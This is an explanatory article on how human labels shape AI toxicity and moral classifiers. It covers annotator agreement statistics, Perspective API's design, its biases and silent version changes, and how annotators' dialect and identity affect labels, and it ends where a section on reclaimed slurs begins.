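# Using AI to judge toxicity and moral content in text, and the limits set by human labels

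## How texts are labelled and how models are scored against the labels

Toxicity detection software identifies rude, hostile or abusive text, and moral classification software sorts text by its moral content. Both depend on labels, which are the answers people record when they read sample texts. Developers train a model on these labels or grade it against them. People often label the same text differently, which causes much of the difficulty in the field.

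Jigsaw, a unit of Google, defines toxicity as language so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and many datasets use this definition. Hate speech is a narrower category, covering language that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion.

Website operators need toxicity detection because they host more text than moderators can read. English Wikipedia forbids personal attacks, but its discussion pages held 63 million comments when *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) studied them. The paper estimated that fewer than one in five attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. Developers of language models can also use toxicity classifiers to filter training text and check their models' output.

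Moral classification covers two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is judging whether a described act is wrong. For example, an annotator (a person who labels texts for a dataset) reads "I kept the extra change the cashier handed me by mistake" and decides whether that was wrong. Chatbot developers want these labels so that they can check whether a model's moral judgments match human ones. The second task is identifying which moral values a text expresses, often from a fixed list such as the moral foundations, a psychological theory's set of basic concerns like care and loyalty. An annotator who reads "Families who paid in for forty years deserve better than this" records an appeal to fairness, whether or not they agree with it. Social scientists want these labels so that they can count moral appeals in speeches or news. Annotators who disagree on the first task may hold different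 ethical views, while disagreement on the second means they interpreted the author differently.

### From a comment to a training example

Suppose one Wikipedia editor writes to another, "Nobody who can read would have made this edit." We can trace what would happen to this comment under Wulczyn and colleagues' procedure.

The researchers drew 37,611 comments at random and found that only 0.9% were attacks, too few for a classifier to learn from. They added 78,126 comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of those were attacks. They asked annotators "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?", with separate boxes for categories such as an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party or a quoted attack. They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators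 agreed most.

The annotators came from a crowdsourcing platform and had to pass a ten-question test. Anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70% lost access to the task, which removed about the worst 2%. At least ten people judged every comment. If seven of ten call the remark about reading an attack, the majority label is "attack", and the text with that label becomes one training example. The researchers held back 40% of the comments for tuning and testing.

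*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the Civil Comments dataset, which contains 1.8 million comments from online forums. Raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", and the published value is the share who judged the comment toxic. Users of the data commonly turn that share into a yes or no. The version on Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation* page counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, and about 8% of the comments meet that threshold.

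Few published papers explain such decisions. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had run or done labelling work, and concluded that teams treat many of the choices as defaults. Their main complaint is that teams use agreement between annotators as proof of quality because it is easy to calculate, although annotators can agree while all misreading the construct (what the label is supposed to measure). Choosing a question by how well people agree on it carries this risk. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged the problem, noting that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's own community.

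### Fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting

Developers can turn labels into a classifier by fine-tuning, which means showing an existing language model thousands of labelled texts and adjusting its weights until its output comes close to the labels. (Earlier, Wulczyn and colleagues trained much simpler models from scratch on short strings of characters.) The model learns what the annotators meant by "attack" only from the labelled examples, and it learns their mistakes the same way. If the policy changes, developers need new labels and have to retrain the model.

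Zero-shot prompting needs no labelled examples. The developer writes an instruction, such as a definition of toxicity followed by a yes-or-no question, and a large language model answers it for each text. To change the policy, the developer rewrites the instruction. The answers depend on the instruction's wording and on what the model learned to associate with words like "toxic" during its earlier training. The developer still needs human labels to evaluate the answers.

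The two methods can also be combined. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to label about 125,000 Reddit comments for training, and had people label just under 3,000 for testing. A smaller model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels kept much of the larger model's performance at far lower cost. The paper also shows how easily the definition of toxicity can shift between steps. To find threads likely to contain toxicity, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether a comment was hate speech, a narrower category. Human annotators later answered a much broader question, whether a comment might come across as toxic, polarizing or otherwise negative toward a group or individual.

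### Counting a model's errors

Suppose a model reads 1,000 comments, 80 of which have a reference label of toxic. A reference label is the answer that graders treat as correct, and they often call it ground truth.

| | Reference label: toxic | Reference label: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

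All the usual measures come from these four inner cells.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged comments that are toxic | 60 / 100 | 0.60 |
| Recall: share of toxic comments that the model finds | 60 / 80 | 0.75 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |
| False positive rate: share of non-toxic comments that the model flags | 40 / 920 | 0.043 |
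| False negative rate: share of toxic comments that the model misses | 20 / 80 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of the accuracy on toxic and on non-toxic comments | (60 / 80 + 880 / 920) / 2 | 0.85 |

Plain accuracy is 94%, only two points above the 92% that a model would reach by never flagging anything. Such a model would have a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

Some of these numbers depend heavily on how common toxic text is. On a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, the same model would find 75 of the 100 toxic comments in a sample of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 430 others. Precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.15 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.25, while recall, both error rates and balanced accuracy would stay the same. So a precision figure from a dataset that researchers have enriched with toxic text, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, will overstate the model's precision on ordinary traffic.

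Most classifiers give each comment a score between 0 and 1, and people choose a threshold above which a comment is flagged. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, at which false positives and false negatives were equal in number in their random sample of comments. Precision and recall were both 0.63, and the false positive rate was 0.0034. About one harmless comment in 300 was flagged, but more than a third of all flags were wrong because harmless comments outnumber attacks by about a hundred to one. Because the two kinds of error cancel out, this threshold works for estimating how many Wikipedia comments are attacks, but it would be a poor basis for blocking people automatically.

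Researchers often compare models by AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require picking a threshold. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

### Agreement beyond chance

Every figure in those tables is calculated by treating the reference label as correct, so it matters how often annotators agree. For example, two annotators might label the same 100 comments and each call 20 of them toxic, with 10 comments in both sets. They would also agree that 70 comments are not toxic, so they would agree on 80 in all.

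Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Two people who handed out labels at random, at the same rates, would both say "toxic" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the comments and both say "not toxic" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is twice the observed agreement minus one:

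PABAK = 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60

PABAK uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at 0.50 instead of 0.68, which accounts for the whole gap between the two coefficients. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is higher because both annotators label most comments "not toxic" and would often agree even without reading them. PABAK ignores the rarity of toxic labels and treats the two answers as equally likely. For somebody building a toxicity dataset, kappa's lower score better reflects the practical problem, because both annotators chose "toxic" for only 10 of the 30 comments that at least one of them called toxic.

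A drawback of kappa is that it changes with how common each label is, even when the rate of agreement stays the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two examiners who graded dogs' eyes for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, nearly all of them healthy enough to pass, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equal, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The same effect appears in toxicity data. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two annotators looking for personal attacks agreed on 96 of 100 comments, but kappa was only 0.69, which happens when each annotator finds about seven attacks. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted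 kappa (PABAK) alongside kappa to help interpret it, not to replace it.

Related coefficients measure agreement among larger groups of annotators. Wulczyn and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks, in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse. Schouten and colleagues, with three annotators per comment, found a Fleiss's kappa for toxicity of 0.32 in German and Dutch and 0.60 in Turkish. Both the comments and the annotators differed between languages, so these figures do not show that toxicity is easier to recognise in Turkish.

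### Why annotators disagree, and what a vote can repair

Annotators disagree about toxic or moral content for three main reasons: carelessness, ambiguity in the text, and different standards. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of each from tweets that five crowd workers labelled as offensive or not. Somebody marked "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive, which must have been a mistake. A headline quoting an armed bystander's taunt to protesters is ambiguous, because a reader may take the quoted words for the tweeter's own. Some readers are offended by a casual swear word in a tweet about a second wave of covid-19, while others who understand the tweet equally well think the word means nothing.

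A linguist on the team assigned a main cause to 2,574 tweets on which the workers had disagreed. Different standards accounted for 1,699 of them, about two thirds. Ambiguity, including a lack of necessary context, accounted for 863, and carelessness for 12. Carelessness was rare partly because the original dataset had strict quality control. The linguist inferred the causes from the text without asking the workers, and about 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one cause. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets and agreed only partly with the first (kappa of 0.59).

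Majority voting works well against careless mistakes when annotators make them independently. If each annotator mislabels one comment in ten, a majority of three is wrong on about 3 comments in 100 and a majority of five on fewer than 1. But annotators who all skim for the same keywords will make the same mistakes, and voting won't correct them.

When a text is ambiguous because context is missing, showing annotators the author or the rest of the thread would help more than adding annotators. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. Annotators who cannot see the author have to guess, and the majority label records the most common guess.

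When annotators disagree because their standards differ, there may be no error to remove. If 40% of the available annotators consider a certain swear word toxic, a random panel of three will label it toxic by majority vote about 35% of the time, so similar comments get opposite labels depending on who is on the panel. A larger panel makes the labels more consistent, but they then reflect the majority view in the pool, and a different pool could produce the opposite label.

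The way to fix low agreement depends on its cause, which agreement figures do not reveal. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low-agreement answers as errors and refused to pay for them, when disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear instructions or unanswerable items. Asking the same annotators to label the same items again would help to distinguish between causes of disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. If one annotator calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times and another calls it inoffensive both times, they have different standards. If both change their minds about "Oh, that's just perfect", the remark is ambiguous. A single reversal by one person looks like a lapse. Harvey and colleagues quote a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive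 of computational linguistics report this check.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose a label. The remark about reading, which seven of ten annotators called an attack, is labelled 0.7 instead of "attack", which distinguishes it from a comment that all ten called an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues trained the same models on both kinds of label. For their best design, soft labels raised the correlation between the model's scores and the share of annotators who saw an attack from 0.59 to 0.68, as one would expect. They also raised the AUC slightly, from 0.959 to 0.966, which is more surprising because the AUC was measured against majority labels. Training on how divided annotators were helped the model predict the majority's choice. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) similarly found that offensive-language examples with low agreement were still useful for training,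 so discarding them wastes information.

Soft labels also have limits. The share among ten annotators is only a rough estimate of the share in the whole pool. If 60% of the pool would call a comment an attack, seven or more of ten randomly chosen annotators will do so 38% of the time. A label of 0.7 also doesn't show whether the other three annotators were careless, were confused or had a different opinion.

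The choice of label also changes what the model's score means. A score of 0.7 from a model trained on soft labels is a prediction that seven in ten annotators would call the comment an attack, while the same score from a model trained on majority labels means a 70% probability that most annotators would. Neither score measures severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious one that half the annotators miss.

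## Perspective API, the toxicity score that research came to depend on

Perspective API is a free service that scores text for toxicity. A website or a researcher sends it a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1, typically in about a tenth of a second. Google and Jigsaw launched it in 2017 for publishers that found moderation too slow and expensive. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, gives the example of The New York Times, where a team read about 11,000 comments a day but could open comments on only about 10% of articles. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers also adopted it, and it became the usual way to measure toxicity in fields as different as political science and language model testing. Jigsaw will close it on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to recompute the scores behind many published results.

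Jigsaw trained the first model on hundreds of thousands of comments that people had labelled. It has since published large datasets from the project, including the Civil Comments data described earlier and about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which some 5,000 crowd workers rated for toxicity. But researchers at Conversation AI, the project that produced the models, also trained them on comments that contributors wanted to keep private, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the full training set.

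The service grew to cover 18 languages. According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, it also returns separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, though most research has used only the main toxicity score.

Conversation AI advised against using the scores to moderate automatically, because "the models make too many errors", and suggested using them to help moderators choose what to read. A plugin from the Coral Project, which makes comment software for publishers, nevertheless rejects any comment that scores above a threshold, set to 0.8 by default.

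### The definition and the labels

Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical history of the service, points out that the annotation instructions accepted either condition alone. A gruff "read the damn rules" that bothers nobody could therefore count as toxic, as could polite comments that drive people away by bringing every thread back to the same subject. The model learned this broader category rather than the one in the definition that users of the score read. Google's launch announcement was closer to the labels, since it described toxic comments as ones people had called "toxic" or likely to make someone leave.

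Toxic comments also may not reliably make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which people spent less time on their social media feeds after toxic content was removed. This doesn't settle the question, because someone can leave a toxic thread and still keep scrolling. But it suggests that the same comment repels some readers and holds the attention of others, and an annotator who sees only the text has to guess which readers to imagine.

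### What a score of 0.8 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. One would read the output of a model trained on soft labels this way. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading, arguing that the score does not correspond to agreement among annotators, to severity or to how common toxic text is, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

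Hardly any real forum has an even split of toxic and harmless comments. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in the evenly split dataset are toxic. A toxic comment is then four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. On a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 11.5 to 1, so only 4 / (4 + 11.5), or about 26%, of the comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic.

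This matters a good deal to a researcher who reports what share of a forum is toxic, but less to a moderator who reads the highest-scoring comments first, since normalisation doesn't change their order.

Even if the documentation were right, "8 out of 10 people" would depend on who was asked. Perspective gave a score of 0.5 to one comment in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family". In the study's control group, 80% of raters called it toxic, but nobody in a group of LGBTQ raters did.

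Most studies turn the score into a yes or no. Some have used a threshold of 0.5 and others 0.7, so two teams could report different amounts of toxicity in the same tweets. Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often don't report which threshold they used. Jigsaw suggested thresholds, but researchers had validated them only for particular datasets and tasks.

The model also scores each text without the conversation around it, so an insult gets the same score whether a stranger aims it at someone, a friend says it as a joke or a victim quotes it in a complaint. The service reads only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. A study that Jigsaw lists among its own research found that many annotators' labels changed depending on whether they could see the surrounding conversation. Yet giving classifiers the same context did not make them more accurate,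 so at the time Jigsaw could not have solved the problem just by adding the conversation to the model's input.

### "I am a gay man"

In 2017 users noticed that Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain groups. Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a data conference, show a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today."

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for machine learning students, explains that before the complaints, Jigsaw had tested the model on held-out comments, where it did well, and had audited the raters' labels for accuracy. Only a second audit, done afterward, showed that most of the training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Checking labels one at a time could not have revealed this, because the problem was which comments the dataset contained.

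Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) clarified the cause in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* by counting words in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing the word must have been toxic. The model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, so it gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score.

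The researchers fixed part of the problem by adding to the training data 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. Then they tested the new model on 77,000 artificial sentences that combined identity terms with plainly harmless or hateful phrases. The differences between terms in false positive rate shrank by 29%. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages made the differences slightly larger, so the choice of passages mattered. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed (the AUC went from 0.960 to 0.959).

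Borkan and colleagues later compared Perspective's first public toxicity model with its sixth, which included this fix. Using artificial sentences, they measured how often a toxic sentence about some other group scored higher than a harmless sentence about the group in question. For sentences with the word "homosexual", this rose from 43%, which is below chance, to 91%. For "gay", it rose from 57% to 84%. Results on real comments improved less, so the artificial sentences had made the repair look more complete than it was. On short comments, the newer model did better for most groups, but not for Black and Asian people, the groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Across comments of all lengths, results changed little.

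In a statement printed by Fortune (2017), Jigsaw called Perspective an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time". The company's response was better than this suggests. It published an account of the failure and the method for reducing it, paid for labels of the identities mentioned in 450,000 comments, and ran a public competition to build less biased models. Hartmann and colleagues, otherwise severe critics, call this openness rare among commercial providers.

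Some of the bias persisted despite these efforts or was of a kind they did not address. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that, in a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German, texts containing "as a Black person" or "as a gay" were much more likely to count as toxic than the same texts with other adjectives. Hartmann and colleagues cite other researchers' findings that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages, and that the service flagged African American English too often. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, so outsiders could measure these gaps but could not trace them to the raters, the instructions or the sample.

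### Toxicity as a stand-in for political incivility

Political scientists who wanted to know whether politicians were becoming ruder could use Perspective to score every tweet for free. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) used an AI classifier to score all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009, and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list the paper among those that used the toxicity score to measure a different construct without acknowledging the difference.

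In 2025, Gervais, Dye and Chin tested how wide that gap was by comparing Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal at that threshold, two thirds of the flagged tweets would be civil and two thirds of the uncivil ones would go unflagged.

Such a low figure does not by itself invalidate the 23% rise. F1 drops when the thing being counted is rare, and errors that stay the same from year to year largely cancel out in a trend. But the errors may change. If politicians began to tweet more about violent crime, the vocabulary alone might push scores up. Averaging over many texts does not always fix the problem either. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) collected human ratings for a month of three American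 news programmes. People saw clear differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective could not reliably tell them apart, largely because its scores were noisy for speech in the range from civil to borderline. News broadcasts differ from tweets, so the trend in Congress may still be real. Confirming it would require human ratings of tweets from different years.

Researchers have started to write their own definitions for language models to apply. Motte, studying congressional tweets from 2017 to 2022, kept Perspective's toxicity score as the main measure but added a language model with a definition that excludes respectful criticism. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in May 2026 to score politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. Its instructions assign 0 to criticism of a policy or party that contains no insult, contempt or similar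 attack. It also named the exact version of the model, which Perspective's users could not do. The study also found incivility rising, which lends some support to the direction of the earlier result, though not its size.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its models, since slurs and coded language keep changing. But it published no version numbers and did not announce every update. A researcher who scored the same sentence twice, a year apart, could get different results without knowing why.

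Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. The set's creators had scored it with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon's team rescored the same text in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a 46% drop, although the researchers report it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

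The changes also affected HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tasks. HELM's maintainers scored each model's outputs only when they added the model, so the table mixed results from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, 13 had a different share of toxic outputs and 24 had a different rank. In the ranking, which runs from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd. Its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, so the jump reflects how close the models' scores were as much as the size of the update. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

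Research on making models less toxic had a more systematic problem. Researchers proposing a new method often copied the published scores of older methods instead of scoring the old outputs again. Because newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores, a new method could look better than its rivals without being any better. Scores could shift within months. UDDIA, a method that had appeared only a few months before the rescoring, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on a measure that takes the worst of 25 outputs per prompt, although its text had not changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing methods rescore all the text.

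### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

To see how far the dependence went, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| How the paper used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discourse in social science | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
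| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model given the same extracts agreed on the type of use about 80% of the time, so some papers might belong in a different row. Still, 140 of the papers relied on the score as a measuring instrument. The 83 comparisons don't establish that the score is a sound measure, because many of the test sets used labels from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme. A good result on those sets only confirms that the model learned the scheme.

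Companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used Perspective. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said developers had begun to score their models' output with Perspective and to remove text it flagged from their training data.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that these uses are circular. Researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores and trained models on those labels, while developers used the same scores to filter training text. Both groups then evaluated the resulting models with Perspective, or with benchmarks labelled with its scores.

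When a developer uses Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the trained model, its errors can go unnoticed. Perspective tends to flag slurs that a community has reclaimed, so filtering with it deletes much of that community's writing, and the trained model seldom produces anything similar. Perspective then gives the model a good score, and nobody learns that anything is missing. Perspective also tends to miss hateful text that uses insinuation instead of slurs. This text passes the filter, the model learns to imitate it, and Perspective misses it again when grading the model's output. A human grader might have caught both errors.

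Vasserman had already warned about part of this. People online attack some groups so often that removing toxic text can remove too much of what anyone writes about those groups, and the model may come to treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a toxic word. The size of the effect remains unknown. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for the circle rests on their review and on qualitative evidence, and they have not measured how much an error grows from one stage to the next.

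### Why researchers kept using it

Perspective was free and fast, and the text needed no preparation. Jigsaw raised users' quotas on request, so a graduate student could score millions of comments without a budget. Jigsaw also published much of its data, papers on Perspective's architecture, and model cards, which are short documents on how a model works and where it fails. Wide use became another reason to choose the score, because researchers could compare their results with earlier ones, or seemed able to before the rescoring.

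The alternatives to Perspective were often worse. In 2025 Tonneau and colleagues tested hate speech detection on a representative sample of one day's tweets, so hateful posts were as rare as they are in reality. Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective's results as very poor and those of the academic models as even worse. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) built a classifier that beat Perspective on the Civil Comments test set. But those comments come from a platform that closed in 2017, and we can't infer from that result which classifier would do better on a random day's tweets.

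Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective's failures are well documented because Jigsaw published so much, and that the volume of criticism doesn't show that closed competitors were better. They add that they may have underplayed settings where the tool worked well. One such setting is probably helping moderators decide which comments to read first, since this needs only a rough ordering and leaves the decision to a person.

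### The closure and what could replace it

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to progress in AI, which has left "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and says that Jigsaw's mission is moving on to new challenges. The company stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and is not offering direct help with migration. Its explanation is plausible for new work, because researchers can now write a definition and give it to a language model. But researchers who rerun older Perspective studies on a different model cannot expect the same numbers.

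To preserve what they could of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through the service between May and August 2026 and released 5.9 million sets of scores, with the date of each query but without the texts. Future researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. But it covers only the 2026 models, so it cannot show what scores the service would have given in 2019, and it has no scores for text outside those datasets.

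They also set out ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Number every version and record the model, data and metric behind each result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
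| Multilinguality | Test each language and report the results separately |
| Independence | Stay open-source, outside any vendor's control and separate from the systems it grades |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and annotation instructions to audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the findings and repairs |
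| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service |

They judge that no existing classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model without renaming it, which would recreate the problem Pozzobon's team found. Guard models let users supply their own policy, but the results then depend on how carefully they write it and track revisions.

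Some of the requirements conflict. Judging a comment in context requires collecting data about who wrote it and whom it targets, and publishing annotators' demographics exposes people who may already be vulnerable. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this but do not resolve it. They have not tested any system against the list or estimated what one would cost. They also concede that the list mainly reflects researchers' priorities, with less input from moderators, affected communities and people outside the English-speaking West.

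They point to Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, as a precedent for a handover. It began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, when it might otherwise have shut down. They have asked Jigsaw to do something similar, or at least to release its past models and annotation guidelines, which would let others rerun the old studies.

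## How annotators' identity and beliefs change toxicity labels

People disagree about what is toxic partly because they speak different dialects, hold different political views and have had different experiences of abuse. The labels in a dataset therefore depend on which annotators its creators hired. Outsiders could not check whether biased labels caused Perspective to flag African American English too often, but researchers have learned more from other datasets and from their own labelling experiments.

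The main question is how much of the disagreement comes from missing context, such as a tweet's author or dialect, and how much from annotators' different standards.

### African American English in two Twitter datasets

African American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Some of its everyday expressions sound like insults to outsiders. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in AAE, a score of 95%.

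In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) published that comparison and then looked for the same pattern in human labels. They studied two popular collections of tweets. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers used an existing language model to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely the tweet was to be in AAE.

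That estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Its correlations with the labels for hate were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14). The 0.14 fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets with the spelling of the n-word that Black speakers often use among themselves, but almost all the other correlations remained when they removed any single word.

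These correlations do not prove that the annotators were wrong. The tweets in the smaller dataset came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, which picks out AAE tweets with strong language. Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two datasets but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets, which also suggests that the collection method raised the correlations. But correlations shrink when toxic tweets are rare, so the collection method may explain only part of the gap.

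Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the smaller dataset wrongly called 46% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9% of non-offensive tweets in the English typical of white users. The other classifier wrongly called 26% of non-abusive AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% for white users' English. Yet the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94%) than on tweets in white users' English (88%). Its 46% false positive rate and 94% accuracy on AAE tweets can both be true only if at most about one in eight of the AAE test tweets had a label other than "offensive". A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

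Those error rates were calculated by treating the human labels as correct, so they leave out any harmless tweet that annotators mislabelled. The researchers therefore ran the classifiers on millions of other tweets. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 39% of being offensive, compared with 19% for tweets in white-aligned English. For users who had stated their own race in a survey, the averages were 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The survey comparison doesn't rely on guessing anyone's dialect, but the paper acknowledges that it assumes the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

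*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect labels, a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse. This could happen if the two often occur together in the training sample, as toxicity and the word "gay" did in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

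### Telling annotators about the dialect or the author

Sap and colleagues tested whether context would change the labels in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They chose 1,351 tweets, stratified by dialect, existing label and dataset, and collected five answers per tweet in each of three conditions. One group of 110 workers saw only the tweet, 143 others also saw its estimated dialect, and another 81 were told the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers in each group were white. The table shows how often they answered "yes", rather than "maybe" or "no", for AAE tweets.

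| Information shown with the tweet | Offensive to me | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Estimated dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on personal offence. So the original annotators would have labelled the same tweets noticeably differently if they had seen one more line of text.

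The instructions gave workers context and also changed the standard for judging toxicity. Both groups that received extra information read that certain words, including the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The instructions about race also included model answers, one of which marked a Black author's tweet containing the n-word as not toxic. Because workers received both information about the author and a rule for applying it, the experiment cannot show which changed their answers. The researchers note that some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Workers labeled fewer tweets offensive, but the new labels were not necessarily more accurate, since workers may have excused some real insults.

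### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within a group

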